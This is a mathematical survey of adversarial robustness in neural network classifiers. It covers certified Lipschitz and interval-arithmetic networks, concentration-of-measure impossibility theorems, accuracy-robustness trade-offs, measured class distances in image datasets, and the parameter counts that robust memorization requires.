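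The argument works in any norm, as long as the same norm measures the separation and the attack. It also extends to multiple classes, with each class's score equal to minus the distance from x to that class. At a point in one of the classes, the correct score exceeds every other by at least 2r. A perturbation reduces this gap by at most 2‖δ‖ and approximation errors reduce it by at most 2η, so the radius is again r − η.

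*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, rounding a locally Lipschitz function gives a classifier that is accurate and robust at radius r. The theorem is about functions in general, but by uniform approximation, a network can match such a function to within η. Whether real classes are separated is an empirical question.

Uniform approximation permits small, steep ripples, but they do not change any label within the guaranteed radius. The derivation gives this guarantee for a trained network only if we know that the network stays within η of h at every point of a region, which is hard to check.

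### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A network that is itself 1-Lipschitz is much easier to check. If its output at x is 0.08, no perturbation smaller than 0.08 can bring the output to zero, whatever function the network approximates. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) gives an example with two class scores, 1.5 and 0.5. A perturbation smaller than 0.5 moves each score by less than 0.5, so the first stays above 1 and the second below 1.

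Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so designers usually limit each layer's constant separately. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen its input. If every matrix has norm at most 1 and the activation is ReLU, which never increases the distance between two inputs, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

This might exclude functions that a robust classifier needs. For example, the slope of |x| never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the first layer maps x to (x, −x), so it has norm √2, and the output layer also has norm √2. If both layers are scaled down to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

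Sorting the hidden values avoids the loss. With the first layer scaled to norm 1, the hidden values are x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting them from smallest to largest gives −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2. Output weights of −1/√2 and 1/√2, which also have norm 1, then give |x| exactly. Cohen and colleagues credit Anil and Lucas with proving that networks of this kind, which sort values in groups, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if they have enough layers. They themselves prove that three layers of weights are enough if each hidden layer sorts all its values together, for functions with one output and perturbations measured in the maximum norm. In their experiments, training with two layers could not fit a simple roof-like shape, which suggests that two are too few, but they did not prove that such a fit is impossible.

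Another approach is to change the architecture. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) shows that certain 1-Lipschitz residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

Plain ReLU networks are also universal in the Euclidean norm. Goujon (2026) proves in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* that ReLU networks whose matrices all have Euclidean norm at most 1 can uniformly approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set, with any number of outputs. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Earlier results had suggested otherwise because such a network cannot compute |x| exactly. ReLU has to flatten part of its input to bend a function, and the norm limit prevents later layers from amplifying the signal to restore the slope.

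Goujon's construction avoids this by going from inputs to outputs in small steps. It starts with a finite set of sample inputs x and their outputs f(x). In a space with room for both, it moves each sample from (x, 0) to (0, f(x)) in J turns of 90°/J. Each turn shrinks everything by a factor of cos(90°/J). With J = 10, about 88% of the original size remains after all the turns, and with J = 100, 98.8% remains, so the loss approaches zero as the network gets deeper. Between the samples, the error stays small because the network and f are both 1-Lipschitz.

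The theorem sets no limit on depth or width, and Goujon points out that it does not show how well such networks train. The choice of norm also matters, because ReLU networks with 1-Lipschitz layers cannot approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions under the maximum norm, which the standard image benchmarks use most.

The function h from the previous derivation is 1-Lipschitz, so these theorems apply to it. In the Euclidean norm, with r = 0.1 and η = 0.02, some layer-limited ReLU network outputs at least 0.08 on all of A and at most −0.08 on all of B. It is robust at the same radius as before, and now evaluating the network once at x is enough to prove that it is robust there.

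### Proofs by interval arithmetic

Another inexpensive kind of proof suits the maximum norm. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can reach any image in a box, in which each pixel has its own interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε]. Interval analysis passes the whole box through the network at once, using rules such as

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

−[a, b] = [−b, −a]

ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

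*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with the unit σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), where x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.6 and 1. The weighted sum lies in [0.3, 1.5], so the output lies between σ(0.3) and σ(1.5), or about 0.57 and 0.82. If an output above 0.5 means class A, this proves that the network assigns every input in the box to A.

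The interval always includes every possible output, but it can be much too wide. For x − x with x in [0, 1], the rules give [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0, because the method treats the two occurrences of x as independent. A network may therefore be robust even if interval analysis cannot prove it.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give two ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function, which is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval analysis gives [0, 3/2] for the first network and the correct [0, 1] for the second. It is easy to see how this happens with two formulas for the same function:

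1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On the interval from 0 to 2, the first formula gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The second gives ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is exact. So whether a robust network is provably robust can depend on how its weights compute the function.

The classical theorem guarantees only that a network's outputs approximate the target function, so Baader and colleagues prove a stronger one. For any continuous function g on a compact set and any η > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the set, interval analysis gives a lower bound within η of the minimum of g on the box and an upper bound within η of the maximum. For single-point boxes, this reduces to ordinary uniform approximation. For attacks in other norms, one can cover the permitted perturbations with boxes.

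The bumps from the usual proof are not good enough here because interval analysis can overestimate the range of their sum. Suppose ten bumps of height 1 add up to the constant function 1. On a box that covers them all, each bump ranges over [0, 1], and interval analysis adds these ranges to get [0, 10].

Baader and colleagues instead cut the graph of g horizontally into slices of height η/2. For each slice they build a network that outputs 1 where g is well above the slice, 0 where g is well below it, and always a value in [0, 1]. On a given box, slices well below the smallest value of g contribute exactly their full height, and slices well above the largest value contribute nothing. The networks for slices in between actually output both 0 and 1 on the box. Only two slices near each end of g's range on the box can add imprecision, so the error at each end is at most η.

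In their illustration, g is −x³ + 3x on the interval from −2 to 2, with five slices and a tolerance of 1.6. For inputs between −1 and 1, interval analysis gives [−2, 1.2], while g ranges over [−2, 2]. The interval misses some values of g because it encloses the network's outputs, and the network only approximates g.

Applying the theorem to h gives the same radius. On a box of radius ε around a member of A, h is at least r − ε, so interval analysis gives a lower end of at least r − ε − η. With r = 0.1 and η = 0.02, interval analysis can prove robustness for every ε below 0.08. Baader and colleagues note that ordinary universal approximation would be enough with a complete verifier, a program that finds a proof whenever the property is true, but such programs do not scale to large networks. The interval theorem makes the robustness of classifiers easier to prove, without making robust classifiers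 available for more tasks.

### The cost of easy proofs

Wang and colleagues extend the interval theorem to nearly all activation functions used in practice. They call an activation squashable if it never decreases and levels off on both sides, or if it can be used to build such a function. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and stays at 1 from there.

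Their construction, like that of Baader and colleagues, is exponential in the size of the domain. In the original version, each slice network needs a bump for every grid-aligned box on which g is high enough, because any such input box has to fit inside the flat top of a single bump. If the grid divides each input's range into ten cells, there are 55 ways to choose a side of at least one cell, so there can be up to 55ⁿ boxes for n inputs. Even a small image of a handwritten digit, at 28 × 28 pixels, has 784 inputs, which allows up to 55⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

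A cleverer construction might be smaller, but Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient general method exists, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. They consider estimating the smallest and largest outputs of a given network whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. This is NP-hard for any error tolerance below 1/2. At 1/2 or above it is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both is always close enough. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network whose largest output is well above 1/2 if some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true, and well below 1/2 otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the maximum would therefore show whether such an assignment exists.

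If an efficient procedure could convert any network into one with accurate intervals, a single run of interval analysis on the converted network would solve this problem. So getting a provably robust network can be hard even when starting from a robust one. For ordinary approximation the corresponding task is trivial, since a network approximates itself perfectly. This is a worst-case result, however, and the networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, so converting a particular image classifier could be easier.

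These theorems also assume exact real numbers, while software uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and range. Rounding breaks some of the constructions. For example, Baader and colleagues use a small ReLU network to compute the smaller of two numbers, and it can fail when one number is 1 and the other is so small that their sum rounds to 1.

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves an interval theorem for floating-point networks. For any target function with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a network whose interval bounds exactly match the target's smallest and largest values on every box with coordinates between −1 and 1. The target may have jumps. This is possible because there are only finitely many inputs to get right, although each coordinate can take about two billion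 single-precision values between −1 and 1.

The theorem holds even with the identity as the activation. In exact arithmetic, such a network could compute only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, but rounding errors make it nonlinear. Probably no one would want to build a classifier this way, but the result shows how little an existence theorem requires of a network.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental limit on the expressiveness of provably robust floating-point networks. They show in a corollary that if a classifier is robust at some radius on a set of inputs, then there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions on those inputs and is provably robust at the same radius. The corollary assumes a robust classifier exists, so it cannot show that a given task has one.

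### Capacity or the optimizer?

If a trained network has satisfactory properties, Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that there is another network that is about as accurate, and about as easy to certify with intervals as the first is with a complete verifier. They conclude that if a search for this second network fails, "either n did not possess the required capacity or the optimizer was unsuccessful", where n is the network the search produced.

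The inference is correct for the case they describe, if "capacity" and "optimizer" are defined broadly enough. The second network exists, so either the chosen architecture cannot represent it or the optimizer failed to find it. But a complete verifier would find adversarial examples for a fragile first network, and a close enough approximation would be fragile in the same places. So unless someone has shown that a robust classifier exists for the task, a failure to train a certified and accurate one could also mean that there is none to approximate.

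Capacity also depends on more than the number of units. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, study points on a line that are 2 apart and have alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify them robustly, but interval analysis cannot prove robustness at radius α for any such ReLU network, however wide, once there are 2/α + 5 points (with 2/α rounded up), or nine points for a radius of 0.5. To go up and down repeatedly, the network has to combine units whose slopes cancel, whereas interval analysis adds the sizes of the slopes. Adding layers can solve this problem.

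Mirman and colleagues show that, for a simple set of three points on a line, no ReLU network of any depth lets interval analysis prove every valid robustness claim right up to the boundaries between the classes. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which always leaves a tolerance η. For each radius short of the boundary there is a network that works, but no single network works for all of them. Training a network to make all these claims provable will therefore fail, even with unlimited capacity and a perfect optimizer.

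The word "optimizer" must also be understood broadly enough to include the choice of loss, since standard training does not reward robustness. Given the hardness result of Wang and colleagues, a search may also fail because no efficient search exists for the general problem, and a better optimizer would then be of limited help.

A lack of robustness may also come from the training data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example with two classes in the plane and a gap between them. Any line through the gap that separates the classes is perfectly accurate, but only one line stays as far as possible from both, and finding it takes examples close to the edges of the gap. Without them, a tilted line can keep the full distance from every training example and still pass too close to members of the classes that are missing from the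 training set. A linear classifier has enough capacity for this problem, and the optimizer has fit the available data as well as it can, so more examples near the gap would help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

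## Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for the task

The derivation of a robust network in the previous section assumed that the classes are separated. Several papers from 2018 prove that some tasks have no classifier that is both accurate and robust. It is harder to say whether recognizing photographs is one of these tasks, because that depends on how photographs are distributed among all possible images, which nobody can write down.

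### Concentration of measure

Most of the proofs use concentration of measure, which means that in high-dimensional space almost every point lies close to any set of modest probability. This is easiest to see on a sphere.

A random point on the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018. If the first coordinate is height, the northern half of the sphere is the part with positive height. A random point in the southern half is usually only about 0.018 below the equator, and the northern half together with all points within 0.05 of it covers about 99.7% of the sphere. On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, the same region covers only 52.5% of the surface.

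The isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a half sphere grows least when one adds every point within a given distance. At least about 99.7% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.05 of any set that covers half of it. For a set that covers only 1%, the worst case is a cap around the pole. The cap begins at a height of 0.042, so the same 99.7% of the sphere lies within 0.092 of it. Two random points on the sphere, by comparison, are typically 1.41 apart.

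### Mistakes on two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier's mistakes on two classes of points, one spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points only along their own sphere, which kept the correct label the same, found mistakes. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake found was 0.18.

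"Adversarial Spheres" studies classifiers that tell apart points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions. It proves that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, to the nearest misclassified point on that sphere is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only roughly doubles this bound, from 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, to 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21.

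A perfect classifier exists for the task of separating two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 centered at the origin. It checks whether a point's distance from the origin is below or above 1.15, so no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to get a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest sample. In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. Linking all pairs within a distance slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. Even though a robust classifier exists for this task, training can still leave rare mistakes close to most points.

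Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset behave like the spheres. One of their networks had an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest mistake was on average 1.3 from a digit. They constructed a region that contains about 1% of the digits and lies on average 6.59 from a digit. A classifier that misclassified only the images in that region would be about as accurate as the network and much more robust, so the geometry of the digits does not force mistakes to be this close.

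### Classes spread through a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 fill an n-dimensional cube. The theorem assumes that the classifier labels every point of the cube, that the label in question covers at most half of it, and that the class has a probability density that never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and more concentrated classes have a larger U. For a random member of the class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it, or gives a different label to some point within Euclidean distance ε, is at least

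1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the result in this form, correcting a misprint in the original. In the proof, the points with other labels make up at least half the cube, so by concentration of measure almost all of the cube lies within ε of them. The safe points, which are more than ε away, therefore have a tiny total volume. If a class has density at most U, the probability that a point drawn from it is safe is at most U times that volume.

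With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99%, even though ε is small compared with the distance of 55 between opposite corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube. The result is much weaker for the maximum norm. At the usual ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that the bound can't be improved much, because some sets grow almost as slowly as the formula allows.

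Here, an "adversarial example" is any small change to an input that changes the classifier's label, even if the new label is correct. If the classes together cover the whole cube, a perfect classifier changes its label exactly where the correct answer changes. For such data, the theorem shows that a small change to an input can usually change the correct answer, so the perturbation set is too large for the task.

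### Dimension or data?

Enlarging images can raise their dimension without making them inherently harder to defend. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Networks with standard training became easier to fool as the images grew, but the limit on all classifiers did not tighten. The researchers prove that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length ε, every classifier of the enlarged ones is vulnerable at length bε, and vice versa. The images are also b times as long, so the limit is unchanged relative to their length. In the theorem, U rises with the dimension and cancels its effect.

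Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels to CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Both tasks have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. Photographs vary in more ways than digits do, which suggests a smaller U. But the comparison is between trained networks, so some or all of the difference could come from training.

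For real images, U appears to be very large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box they could around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e⁻²⁴⁵⁸, so U is at least e²⁴⁵⁸. For a U that large, the formula is informative only for perturbations longer than about 28, which is the length of a change of half the full range to every pixel value. The researchers had to pad each class of 300 photographs with altered copies to make the calculation possible, so the true volume is probably larger, but it would have to be vastly larger to matter. For the formula to be informative about a change of 8/255 to every value, which has length 1.74, U must be below about 150,000. The class would then fill at least 1/150,000 of the cube, so at least one in 150,000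 images of random static would have to be a possible photograph of the seeds.

If the volume is small, the cube theorem gives no reason to think that a robust classifier is impossible. Such a classifier still might not exist, because the classes could lie next to each other.

The same researchers trained networks on images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. As the resolution rose, attacks succeeded with smaller changes per pixel. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change at which attacks succeeded on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. The researchers leave open whether geometry or network architecture is responsible. The cause seems to be the networks, because the best achievable robustness at a given accuracy cannot fall as images get larger. A classifier for large images can first shrink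 them by averaging blocks of pixels. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier is at least as robust per pixel as the small-image classifier it uses, with the same ordinary accuracy.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption about the data. A generator g takes d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into an image, as many image-generating networks do. Let L be its Lipschitz constant. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images within distance η of one with a different label is at least

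1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their typical length is √d, the same as that of the list of random numbers, and L = 1, then a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of the length of an image when d = 100, and 2% when d = 10,000. The result depends on how many independent ways the images can vary and how smoothly they do so, and the number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

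Smoothness is a strong assumption. If a gradual change in the random numbers turns a cat gradually into a dog, the generator also produces everything in between, and the two classes are not separated. The theorem allows generators with jumps, but the bound gets weaker as the jumps get larger.

Using a generator with d = 100, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that for any CIFAR-10 classifier, a quarter of images can be moved to a different label by a change no longer than a tenth of the typical image length. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding distance was about 0.2% of the image length, fifty times smaller. An image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, and a tenth of that, 2.8, is longer than any change the 8/255 benchmark permits. The estimate is therefore compatible with classifiers much more robust than the ones they tested.

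### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where a fairly accurate classifier can be robust but a very accurate one cannot. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly correlated with y.

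Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier should therefore rely on the weak features to achieve the highest accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Lowering each weak feature by 0.06 when y = +1 moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean for the other label. The average of the weak features then has the right sign about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

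No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks identical to an unattacked example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it is right about one only when it is wrong about the other. Unattacked examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong about at most a fifth of them, so it can be right about at most a fifth of their attacked counterparts. Those counterparts make up 95% of attacked examples, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the ordinary error rate is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. The limit is 76% at 96% accuracy and 95% at 95% accuracy.

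More data would not resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict is a property of the distribution. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that real images differ from the toy task. The toy classes overlap, since normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The theorem also requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class means.

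### Distances between classes in image datasets

To support that reply, the same paper measures the maximum-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. A classifier can be robust on all of these images at any radius below half the smallest of these distances.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
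| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger. Half the distance exceeds the usual ε in every case, and is more than three times ε for CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to these tasks.

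Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier could have under attack. If the attacker may move each image by up to β, two images from different classes that are less than 2β apart can become the same input, and any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. They count the largest possible number of such pairs, using each image only once. If there are two classes of 1,000 images each and 100 pairs, every classifier makes at least 100 mistakes on the 2,000 images, an error rate of 5%. They prove that some classifier achieves this minimum. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, extends the result from finite sets to general distributions.

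They applied it to two classes at a time, with 2,000 training images from each. In the maximum norm, the classes were so far apart that the bounds were uninformative. In the Euclidean norm, adversarial training had a higher error than the theoretical minimum. On CIFAR-10 it stopped converging at β = 1.5, although β would have to be far larger to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. The limit on all classifiers therefore does not explain the failures of trained networks on these images.

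### What a finite sample can show

Both sets of measurements come from samples of images, and the values for the whole distribution could differ. The smallest distance between classes can only shrink as images are added. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.88 for 10,000 MNIST digits, compared with 0.212 and 0.737 for the full training sets. The transport bound has a similar bias. The best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample, so the minimum error in a sample is, on average, lower than the true minimum.

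In high dimensions, separation between the classes in a sample can also be almost no evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the closest two were 1.25 apart. If we labeled each point by a coin flip, the two classes would be at least 1.25 apart in the sample, but no classifier could predict the label of a new point better than chance.

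Or suppose we label the points by whether they lie in the northern or southern half, which is an easy rule to learn. The sample again shows a gap of at least 1.25, but the true gap is zero, and more than 97% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator. Checking new points against the sample would not reveal the problem, because they would also be far from the old ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution unless the samples represent it well. It argues that close pairs must at least be rare. On the sphere they are so rare that 10,000 points contain none, yet almost every point is still close to the other class.

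The measurements rule out overlap between the perturbed versions of test images from different classes as an explanation for any failures of trained networks on these images. Some function classifies all of the images and their perturbed versions correctly, but it may depend on knowing their labels in advance. The distance between classes is also not enough to predict how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) constructs variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes on which trained networks differ in robust accuracy.

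### Human vision as an existence argument

The best evidence about the whole distribution may be that people can do the task. They recognize new photographs, and a change of 8/255 per pixel rarely makes them see a different object. Their judgements also define the right answers in most image datasets, and researchers choose ε so that those judgements stay the same. If ε is chosen well, a careful viewer's labels are an accurate and robust classifier. This argument applies to any image a person can look at, so it does not depend on finding large gaps between classes in a sample.

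Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, then no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images.

Nobody has attacked a person the way researchers attack networks, because projected gradient descent needs the gradient of the classifier's loss, which can't be computed for a brain. People's resistance to perturbations made for networks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to perturbations made for people would be. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) came closest to such a test. It used perturbations that fooled many vision networks at once, and showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations made people choose the wrong label more often. So quick human vision shares some of the networks'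 weaknesses, though the result does not show that people with time to look can be fooled in the same way. The existence argument depends on the slower judgement, because that judgement sets the labels.

Tsipras and colleagues raise a different doubt. People are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, people may be like the classifier in the toy task that uses only the strong feature. Their performance would then show that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can have the highest accuracy.

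## How large a robust network must be

The constructions used to prove the universal approximation theorems give networks far too large to build, but they only show that a certain size is enough, so a robust network might be much smaller.

### Counting bumps on a grid

The function h is at least r on one class and at most −r on the other when the classes are 2r apart. Suppose r = 0.1, every input lies between 0 and 1, and distance is measured in the maximum norm. One can then stay within 0.02 of h by dividing the input space into cells 0.04 wide and putting a tower over each. With 25 cells along each side, this takes 625 towers for two inputs, 15,625 for three, and 25⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁰⁹⁶, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove a general bound of this kind in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. For any two classes that are 2r apart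 in d dimensions, there is a ReLU network with about (1/((1 − c)r))ᵈ parameters that is robust at radius cr, where c is any number between 0 and 1.

The construction uses a tower for every cell, however simple the function is. Suppose the first pixel is always below 0.4 in one class and above 0.6 in the other. The sign of x₁ − 0.5 then classifies every image correctly, even after any change smaller than 0.1, and computing it needs no hidden units, whether the images have two pixels or 784. The number of towers is therefore an upper bound on the size that robustness requires. Proving a lower bound requires showing that no smaller network is robust.

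### Robust memorization

A more modest goal is robustness around a finite set of training examples. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many parameters this takes. They start with N labelled points in d dimensions and let r be half the smallest Euclidean distance between two points with different labels. A network robustly memorizes the points at radius μ if it outputs the correct label everywhere in a ball of radius μ around each one. The number of parameters needed depends on μ and r only through the robustness ratio λ = μ/r, because the first layer's weights can be rescaled to offset any rescaling of the inputs. The ratio must be below 1, or balls with different labels would touch or overlap.

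A network that need not be robust can memorize any N points with on the order of √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. It can use fewer than one parameter per point because a deep network can store the labels of many points in the digits of a single weight. The matching lower bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that networks of a given size can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with P parameters, the VC dimension is at most on the order of P², so memorizing N points with arbitrary labels takes at least about √N parameters.

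Kim and colleagues prove that the following numbers of parameters are enough for robust memorization, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the d weights needed to read the input:

| Robustness ratio λ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| from 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) λ^(1/2), with a small error |
| from 1/(5√d) to 1 | N d² λ⁴ |

They also prove that some datasets require at least on the order of

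(λ² min(N, d) + 1) d + min(1/√(1 − λ²), √d) √N

In the smallest range of λ, the two bounds agree and robustness requires no extra parameters. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that range ends at λ of about 0.00000007. The lower bound doesn't show that robustness requires extra parameters until λ exceeds about 1/√d, or 0.018. At λ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 2.4 million parameters and the upper bound is about 29 billion, and the true number could lie anywhere between them.

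The small error in the middle range matters because it is the share of each ball that the network labels incorrectly, and an attacker would look for that part. Kim and colleagues can remove the error by adding threshold units, which allow the network's output to jump. They also report that an earlier construction by Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir avoids it with ReLU units alone, using about N parameters.

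One of their datasets shows why robustness can require a wider network. The origin has one label, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0 have the other. A single hidden unit can separate the two classes by adding up the coordinates, since the sum is 0 at the origin and 1 at every other point. But with d = 100, raising each coordinate of the origin by 0.005 raises the sum to 0.5, halfway to the other label. The length of this change is only 0.05, a tenth of the radius r = 0.5. The small changes add up across coordinates, as in the linear account of adversarial examples.

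More hidden units help because they compute more weighted sums of the input, which leaves an attacker fewer directions in which to change the input without changing any of the sums. Kim and colleagues prove that the first layer needs at least λ²d units for this dataset, which is 25 units when d = 100 and λ = 0.5.

The construction for the upper bounds first projects the points onto m dimensions. A suitable projection keeps the points at least about 0.4√(m/d) times as far apart as before, but the balls keep their radius, so m has to grow in proportion to λ²d to keep them from overlapping. For small λ, on the order of log N dimensions are enough. The construction then lays a grid over the projected space. The network doesn't need a tower for each cell because it can calculate the index of the cell containing the input and memorize which label goes with which index.

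### The law of robustness

A network that robustly memorizes its training data may still change very steeply between the balls. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many parameters it takes to fit the data with a function that is smooth everywhere, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is small. They consider n examples with d inputs each and labels that are partly random. With high probability, every function in a family with p parameters that fits the examples more closely than the noise in the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

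√(nd/p)

For n examples in d dimensions, a network with one parameter per example must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d. Keeping the constant from growing with n or d takes on the order of nd parameters, or about d per example. These estimates leave out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits the noise, and they assume inputs have a typical length of about 1.

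The proof works by counting functions. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and we choose a function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By concentration of measure, a smooth function is almost constant over random inputs in high dimensions, so it is very unlikely to be near +1 on half of them and near −1 on the rest. The probability that the chosen function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters of limited size contains roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For there to be a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

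For some data, nd parameters are also enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a smooth function can fit them with a single bump over each point, as high as the point's label. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, for the positions and heights of the bumps, and no grid. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) constructs a smooth ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2n units for well-separated data in high dimensions.

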